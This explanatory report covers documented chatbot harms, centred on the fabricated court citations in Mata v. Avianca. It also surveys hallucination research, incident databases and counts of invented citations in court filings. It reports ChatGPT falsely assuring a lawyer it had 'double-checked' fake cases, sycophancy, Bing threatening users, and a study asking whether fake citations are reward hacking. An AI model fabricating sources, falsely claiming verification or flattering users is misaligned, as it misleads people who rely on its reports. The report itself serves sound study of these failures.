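# Documented harms from deployed AI chatbots: invented court citations, encouragement of self-harm, and threats to users

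## How chatbots produce text and how their harms are recorded

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. The chatbots in wide public use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People use them to draft letters, look up law and write software, and some people confide in them. Some harms from this use are well documented. Lawyers have filed court papers citing decisions that a chatbot made up. Families and regulators have alleged that chatbots encouraged vulnerable users to hurt themselves. Chatbots have also produced threats against their users, sometimes after the users steered them into it.

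Judging such cases takes some knowledge of how a chatbot composes a reply, and of who wrote the incident down and by what rule.

### How a reply comes about

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes which token is likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it rates words like "right" and "around" as likely endings. Because several endings are plausible, the model chooses among them partly by chance, and the same question can get different answers. A harmless reply to a repeated prompt therefore does not show that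 the harmful one never appeared.

This procedure does not look anything up. A model that has learned the format of American appeals court citations can produce one, with party names and a year, for a case that never existed. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement that a model presents as fact. A fabricated citation is a legal hallucination in which the model cites a court decision, or quotes a passage from one, that does not exist.

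A model trained only to predict text needs a second stage of training to become a usable assistant. Before this stage, according to OpenAI (2023), GPT-4 would usually respond to "write a story about a princess" by continuing the sentence, for example with "who loves horses", instead of writing a story. In the second stage, people write sample answers and rate the model's own attempts, and the developer uses those samples and ratings to adjust the model. Developers also use this stage to train the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI spent six months on this stage before releasing GPT-4 and reported, from internal tests, that the new model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. Some harmful replies still get through. People may also rate an answer higher because it agrees with them, which can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree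 with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

A chat also contains text that the user never sees. The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model processes before the user's messages. These may set a tone, a character to play or subjects to avoid. The deployer is often also the developer, the company that trains the model. The system prompt and the conversation so far go into the context window, the text that the model can take into account when it writes its next reply. After several hundred messages of role-play or despair, the deployer's instructions are a small part of that text. Because the instructions and the messages are both text in the same window, a user can word a message so that the model departs from the deployer's instructions, which is called prompt manipulation.

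Many chatbots can search the web or a document collection and add the results to the context window. This helps with recent facts but does not eliminate hallucination. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Guardrails are filters, trained refusals and rules meant to stop harmful output. A filter is often another language model that developers have tuned to classify text. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that when its filters detected a violation, it might refuse to respond, flag the incident for human review or, in extreme cases, suspend the user.

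### Where people can step in

Human oversight means people who can notice a harmful output or pattern, judge it and stop it. They can do so at four points.

Before release, a developer's staff and outside experts try to make the chatbot produce bad output, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers can only cover the conversations they think of, and an hour of short exchanges reveals little about how the chatbot will behave in a conversation that runs for months.

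Once the chatbot is in use, the person who receives an output can check it before relying on it. A lawyer with a legal database can look up a cited case in minutes. People do skip such checks, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. Companion chatbots are built to play a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. A teenager alone at night with one has hardly any chance to check a message, because it can do harm as soon as the teenager reads it.

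The company can also monitor live use. No staff could read every chat, so automated classifiers do most of the monitoring, which counts as human oversight only if flagged chats reach a person with the authority to act on them. Someone must also be able to stop or change the system by ending a conversation, rewriting the system prompt, suspending a feature or withdrawing the model.

Developers increasingly combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. It is meant to prevent harm even if one safeguard fails, but it works less well when the safeguards share a weakness. For example, a filter that scores one message at a time adds little protection if a long conversation makes the model less likely to refuse and each message seems harmless on its own.

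### Three public records

No authority collects all the cases in which these safeguards fail. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reviewed the reporting laws as of May 2026 and found them narrow. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to authorities, which have no mandate to publish the reports. California's law and, from 2027, New York's cover only the most serious events and a handful of leading developers, also without public disclosure. The public therefore learns of these failures mostly from journalists, courts and volunteers.

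The AI Incident Database is a project of an organisation named the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors gather source documents and group them by event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five questions for a new entry:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
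- Is the evidence adequate?

To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A "yes" to causation means that the system played an important part, but a company or a user may also have been to blame.

Under the guide's rules, a fabricated citation becomes an incident once it enters a consequential legal workflow, such as a court filing. If a lawyer catches it in a private draft, it normally stays out of the database. A case in which a built-in safeguard works as designed does not usually count as a near miss either. These rules are sensible for a database of harms, but they exclude most of the cases in which a check succeeded, so readers cannot use the database to tell how often human oversight works.

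The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and far more automated record. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A monitoring service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and another model writes the summaries. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

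The result is broad and rather noisy. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries. One of the newest hazards was a conference speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned about AI. A single fall in the price of Bitcoin appeared twice, under different titles. The monitor also listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped it before the victim lost any money and the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a similar rescue would count as a near miss, which their definition of an incident includes, so the two databases define the word differently.

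Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a much narrower list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He makes discretionary exceptions for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. In one entry with only a weak link to AI, a court in Western Australia held that a self-represented man's authorities were fictitious and said only that he had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that blogs about legal AI.

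### What a count leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of reported harms depends on how much people use the systems, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how readily people notice and report it. If use doubles in a year while the other two factors stay the same, the count doubles even though each conversation is as safe as before. To separate the three factors, an analyst needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations in which users mention self-harm, but companies rarely publish one.

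Their own trial run shows that the numerator can also be hard to measure. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm by a US user, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The twelve entries comprised six cases of individual people, three reports of safety tests and three composite entries, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. The estimate rose so sharply because some entries cover many conversations, not because anyone documented ten thousand new cases.

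Growth figures need the same care. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cited AI Incident Database figures showing that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The OECD partly corrects for growth in AI news by dividing its incidents by all the AI events it detects in the news. Its website describes that share as falling, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the same monitor, describes it as stable. Because the denominator is news coverage, neither trend measures the risk per conversation.

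Press coverage affects how many incidents are recorded. Reporters write up more incidents when AI is in the news, but they cover ordinary failures less as chatbots become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, discusses both effects in the AI Incident Database and suggests that under-reporting is probably much the stronger. Famous companies also draw more coverage. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell investors, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could reflect worse products, more users or more reporters, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. The number of recorded incidents also depends on editors' time. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents,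 nearly six times as many as the next contributor on the list.

Some harms are rarely recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that seldom produce a single reportable event, such as a death or a lawsuit. Legal records are also incomplete, because a fabricated citation enters them only if somebody catches it and the court writes about it. Even for recorded cases, the trackers' totals differ. UNC Law Library found that in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, respectively.

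Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a hard lower bound on harm. That seems right for established harms, but it is too strong a claim for the AI Incident Database as a whole, which by design also records allegations, some of which may be false.

### How strong is the proof?

The evidence in chatbot cases comes in five grades, and a single case often contains several of them.

Among records of harm, a court finding ranks highest, though it covers only what the court had to decide. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, the judge found that lawyers had submitted non-existent decisions and acted in bad faith. He did not rule on the design of ChatGPT.

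A company's admission comes next. It is credible because it usually runs against the company's interest, but companies choose their words. Microsoft confirmed in 2023 that its Bing chatbot could behave erratically in long conversations, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*. This is evidence of the general behaviour, but it does not confirm every exchange that users posted. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to state an admitted event directly and to stay cautious about any harm or cause that remains in dispute. Second-hand admissions need a further check. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* also reports that Microsoft acknowledged a problem, but a language model wrote that summary.

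A saved transcript or other output records what the chatbot wrote. The judge in *Mata* attached a copy of one invented decision, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling, so anyone can read it. A transcript cannot establish what the reader would have done without the chatbot's output, and an excerpt selected by one side may omit messages that change its meaning.

An allegation is a claim in a lawsuit that no court has yet found to be true. Mengesha and colleagues describe wrongful-death suits in which families contend that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Those claims are allegations until a court rules or the company concedes the point, and they remain allegations if the company settles without an admission. Some complaints quote long chat logs, so the chatbot's words may be well documented even though the claim that they caused a death is still unproven.

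Screenshots and social media posts come last. Incident 503 rests partly on users' posts, including one in which Seth Lazar shared what he presented as Bing threatening him and then deleting the message. Without his post, there might have been no public trace of the exchange. But screenshots are easy to fake, and even a genuine one may leave out earlier messages in which the user asked the chatbot to play a villain. Atherton and McGregor accept a first-hand post when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. They tell editors to avoid screenshots of untraceable origin where possible.

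## Mata v. Avianca: six court decisions that did not exist

The chatbot failure in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit, is unusually well documented. The lawyers responsible admitted that they had used ChatGPT, handed over their prompts and its answers, and testified under oath. Judge P. Kevin Castel based his detailed findings of fact, dated 22 June 2023, on this material.

### How the cases got into the brief

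Roberto Mata sued Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit for such claims, so in January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late. Mata's lawyers needed a reason why the limit had been paused, and Avianca's bankruptcy filing in May 2020 was a possible one. US law puts lawsuits against a bankrupt company on hold, and the suit could survive if that hold also paused the two-year limit.

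Steven Schwartz, a litigator for about 30 years, did the research. He could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had limited access to federal cases through its account with Fastcase, a legal database, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

His first prompt asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT gave general remarks and the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law" and to "show me more cases", and it produced names, citations and excerpts for decisions that did not exist.

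LoDuca filed the brief on 1 March 2023 and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had checked it for style and grammar but had read none of the cases it cited.

Avianca's lawyers caught the problem within two weeks. In their reply of 15 March, they said they could not locate most of the cases and listed seven of them in quotation marks. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the brief or offered an explanation.

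### The order to produce the decisions

Castel searched for the cases and could not find several. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time and lied about the reason, writing that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away.

On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. He attached text for eight of the nine decisions and said this was what an unnamed "online database" had made available. The text for six of them came from ChatGPT. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that a button from ChatGPT's screen is visible in five of the scanned attachments.

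The six texts looked like court opinions at a glance. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" lists three real federal judges as its panel, though one of them sat on a different appeals court. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline refused to board him on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes from one type to another without explanation, and the text stops before reaching a conclusion. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Its citation belongs to an unrelated case, and it relies on other decisions that do not exist. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as precedent. "Miller v. United Airlines" mentions a United bankruptcy in 1992, ten years before the airline filed for one.

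Checking these texts took no technical skill. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided "Varghese" confirmed that the decision was not genuine. Avianca's lawyers looked up the docket numbers printed on "Varghese" and "Miller" and found that they belonged to different cases. By the time of the April filing, Schwartz had already searched for the full text of "Varghese" and failed to find it.

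### What the judge punished

On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT. At the hearing on 8 June he said that he had "failed miserably" to do the follow-up research, as Fortune (2023) reported. "I just never thought it could be made up", he testified. He conceded that he had understood the April orders to mean that the court could not find the cases. Under questioning, he agreed that ChatGPT had been his research, although his affidavit had described it as a supplement.

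Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a legal argument. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw or correct the brief, and after that the court could have punished a filing that was merely unreasonable. Because Castel raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find subjective bad faith, which can include knowing that something is probably false and deliberately avoiding confirming it.

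Castel found that Schwartz showed subjective bad faith in the April affidavit, which presented "Varghese" to the court without disclosing that he had searched for the case and could not find it. The judge wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would have been only objectively unreasonable. He also counted Schwartz's misleading account of his research against him. LoDuca had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about and lied about his vacation.

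Castel therefore penalized the lawyers mainly for what they did after Avianca's challenge. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or his April orders. An early admission might not have fully cleared LoDuca, because Castel also found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the original brief without any inquiry.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm, an amount he considered enough to deter them and others. He took into account their remorse, their clean disciplinary records and the heavy publicity. He also ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions. They had to send each judge a copy of the fake decision bearing that judge's name as well. Castel did not order an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".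 The court dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

### Asking ChatGPT whether a case was real

Schwartz's May affidavit included screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real and it answered yes. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and wrote that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave the same assurance about the other cases.

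His account of this exchange changed. The May affidavit implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he filed. In June he declared that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer would be unreliable. ChatGPT's answer could not have verified the cases at either time. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as further evidence of bad faith.

A check on a citation is useful if it would give a different result when the case does not exist. A Westlaw search would do this, but asking ChatGPT, as Schwartz did, would not. The same model produced both the citation and the assurance that the case was real, and its earlier answers were part of the text it was continuing. As Willison wrote, ChatGPT had no means of double-checking. People who are asked whether they are sure often reply that they have checked again, so a model trained on human writing will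 tend to give that reply whether or not it has checked anything.

Some forms of self-checking help. When Willison asked ChatGPT several times for a summary of "Varghese", it sometimes wrote a realistic one and sometimes replied that it could find no such case. Such inconsistency is a warning sign that software can check for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had models answer each question twice, independently, then compare the answers and decline to respond if they disagreed. On a test of 4,326 factual questions, the scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The remaining errors are ones where the model judged both answers consistent, so agreement is weaker evidence that a case exists than finding it in a database.

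### Why a model invents a case

The same group had published the best-known explanation of hallucination a few months earlier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to both stages of training, the initial text prediction and the later tuning. Three of the group's four members worked at OpenAI at the time.

For the first stage, they compare writing a true statement with a task that is in some sense easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a collection of statements in which half come from error-free training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If the model assigns a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as a verdict of "valid". The theorem is then:

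*rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of wrong verdicts − |V|/|E| − δ*

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of training text those statements make up. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

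The factor of two comes from counting the two kinds of wrong verdict. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test collection, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the rate of wrong verdicts. If the judge rejects true statements, a calibrated model must still put as much probability on statements below the threshold as the training text does. True statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, and the rest goes to false ones.

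A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. A model that has never seen a particular person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is correct, and the theorem shows that errors in judging answers lead to errors in generating them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

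They derive a second bound for arbitrary facts of this kind. The hallucination rate after the first stage should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink as the data grow. For a perfectly calibrated model, the 20% becomes about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

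Court decisions fit this second bound poorly. Kalai and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that one would expect few references to appear only once, because published works tend to be mentioned many times. Yet references are a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a more specific account of that weakness. They treat a model as a device with limited memory that must distinguish a few real facts from an enormous number of plausible false ones. They prove that, even with perfect data and optimal training, the most efficient use of that memory is to recognise all the real facts and also accept some false ones with full confidence. Recognising every real fact while accepting a fraction ε of the false ones requires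 log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per real fact. Cutting false acceptances to 1% takes about 6.6 bits, and cutting them to 0.1% takes about 10. In this idealised setting, no finite amount of memory per fact eliminates them entirely. If false candidates outnumber real ones by a million to one, accepting 0.1% of them still leaves a thousand false candidates for every real one.

Their experiments used random strings and ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. A citation such as "925 F.3d 1339", which gives a volume, a series and a page, is similarly arbitrary, so their account fits "Varghese" better than the bound from facts seen only once does.

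### Why guessing pays

The second stage of training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points per question by guessing and zero by abstaining. If it guesses on a hundred such questions, it gains about ten points and makes about ninety false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

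They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) and is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
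|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on the scoring rule. On the same 4,326 questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 points per hundred questions against −56 for o4-mini.

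Stating the penalty helps only partly. In the 2026 tests, Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models released in 2025 abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better never answering.

### Objections and later tests

The mathematics of the first stage applies to calibrated models, but developers train those models further before release, as they had with ChatGPT before Schwartz used it. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Miao and Kearns in which giving extra weight to selected training examples made a model less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by up to 40%. The setting was small and artificial, but the result supports the claim that calibration and hallucination are linked.

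*Innovation* (2026) raises a technical problem with the 2024 theorem the group built on. In one version of the theorem, the error term grows with the amount of training text, so with enough text the bound no longer guarantees that any hallucination will occur. The paper proves a stronger result on whether hallucination must occur and treats how often it occurs as a separate question.

The test closest to *Mata* came in November 2026. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some with only the first stage of training and others with later stages as well. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained versions but not in the others, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.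 Similarly, in Schwartz's chat log, the first answer cited no cases, and fabricated ones appeared once he asked for case law.

Overall, fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with further training. At least for citations, this fits poorly with the account that the first stage of training creates the errors and the second fails to remove them. It fits better with the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi also built a scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they cited more. But fabrication was not concentrated where the reward explanation predicted, and the models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause.

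Sycophancy may also have contributed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it as a separate source of hallucination. Schwartz asked for support for one side of a legal argument and never asked whether the argument was sound. No one has tested how much his wording mattered.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. The same paper cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu's definition counts even "I don't know" as a failure whenever a correct answer exists. A lawyer would much prefer that answer to a fabricated case.

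Search tools ease the memory problem that Guo and Li describe, because the model no longer has to store every citation, but the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed scoring also has a practical weakness, because users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. Schwartz's prompts asked for cases without indicating how serious a false one would be for him.

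## The spread of invented citations through the courts

When Willison linked to Charlotin's list of court decisions in May 2025, he recalled that he had "naively assumed" the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from repeating the mistake. The list already held 116 cases from 12 countries. By late December it held about 712, about 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports the newest total, 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

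| Date | Cases on the list | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The last column depends on how fast Charlotin found decisions as well as how often courts issued them. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

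Robert's quarterly count for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and stood at 117 for the fourth by late November. The total is still growing, but more slowly than at the start of the year.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they count decisions by date, the other 944 cases on the list are from before 2026. The list had only 712 entries at the end of 2025, so in that case Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older decisions later. Late finds will probably raise the recent quarters too, and the third quarter needs only 86 more cases to match the current figure for the first.

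### Misuse and detection

This count can grow through more use, more frequent errors or better detection. There is decent evidence that use has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four county courts. Almost no complaints showed signs of AI-assisted drafting in 2022, but by 2026 over a third of those examined from Santa Clara County did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco, excluding debt-collection cases.

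These estimates are indirect. Legal prose is formulaic, so it is hard for a detector to distinguish AI writing from a lawyer's. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on control documents and on filings from Charlotin's list, which they could be confident involved AI. They then estimated how many complaints looked more like the hallucinated filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. A careful lawyer's AI-assisted complaint may not look like either, so the method could miss some AI use.

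People also have more reason to look for false citations than they did in 2023. Bloomberg Government reported that opposing lawyers have learned a court may make the other side pay for the hours they spend exposing one. Charlotin started his list only in April 2025 and depends partly on referrals, which a well-known list attracts. Some of the growth in 2025 therefore reflects the start of tracking, but this is unlikely to explain most of it. Judges could already notice that a case was missing from Westlaw without the list, and US entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, according to Vaquill's count of Charlotin's data.

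Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline in 2026. That is plausible, because if more filings involve AI and fewer decisions report hallucinations, the error rate per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped. But judges may also have grown tired of writing about the problem, or the errors may have become harder to spot.

The decline is not clearly visible among American lawyers, either. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for Maryland's bar association, counted 256 US entries for lawyers in 2026 up to 27 July. Vaquill counted 361 up to 10 October. The difference of 105 entries works out to about 1.4 a day after 27 July, slightly more than the 1.2 a day before then. Late finds and small differences in counting could explain the increase, so it is only weak evidence of a rise, but the counts show no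 sign of a fall.

Known cases are very rare as a share of all litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, a ratio of about one in 41,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". The ratio is a poor guide to risk, though, because most of those 40 million cases probably never involved an AI-drafted brief, and the documented cases include only errors that somebody caught. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also describes the known cases as a drop in the ocean, but argues that invented law is dangerous because of the cases that go undetected.

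Some false citations may not come from AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief, *State v. Smith*. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the cases got there, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It found that she had failed to check the cases but did not decide where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that a commercial incident tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. The lawyer's denial does not prove that AI played no part.

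British totals depend on what each source counts. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's running list that includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The bureau's count is wider in one respect, because it covers any undisclosed or faulty use of AI. In one of its cases, which involved no invented law, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into the most tear-jerking victim statement it could.

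### Who files them

People representing themselves account for about 60% of US cases involving invented citations. Langham attributes 308 of the 524 cases in 2025 to them and 208 to lawyers. For 2026 up to late July, the figures are 405 and 256 out of 668. English cases seem to follow the same pattern. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, says people without legal qualifications made most of that year's errors, often in employment tribunals.

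*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, is the best account of the lawyers. On 9 October 2025 she downloaded the US entries from Charlotin's list, kept those that named a lawyer, federal defender or paralegal, and removed a duplicate and two mislabelled cases. This left 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the orders to find out who had submitted each filing, and looked up the size of their firms on websites and in directories. Some cases involved more than one firm, so her final count was 129 firms and government offices.

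| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The 90% figure doesn't establish that small firms are more careless, or how much riskier they are. Pfefferkorn doesn't compare these shares with the share of all American litigators who work in small firms, and she describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. There are still reasons to expect some extra risk. A lawyer working alone has nobody to check a brief and may have a cheaper research subscription, as Schwartz's firm did. Large firms may also catch more errors before a brief reaches a court.

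The lawyer who filed the errors represented the plaintiff in 64 of the 114 cases and the defendant in 35. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case. One family-court lawyer accounted for four cases in 30 days.

Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in the data, but government lawyers have since supplied some of the more striking examples. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use a chatbot, and a rule against using chatbots for legal research might not have covered the search.

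### Tools that search real cases

Filings with invented citations have involved legal research products as well as general chatbots like the one Schwartz used. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinations had most often used chatbots. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 34 cases named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI products in six and those of LexisNexis in three, although both companies own the databases that lawyers use to check citations.

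A year later, Vaquill found a similar mix in a larger set. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 117 named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. The tool is unknown for the other 80% of entries, so any ranking of products is unreliable.

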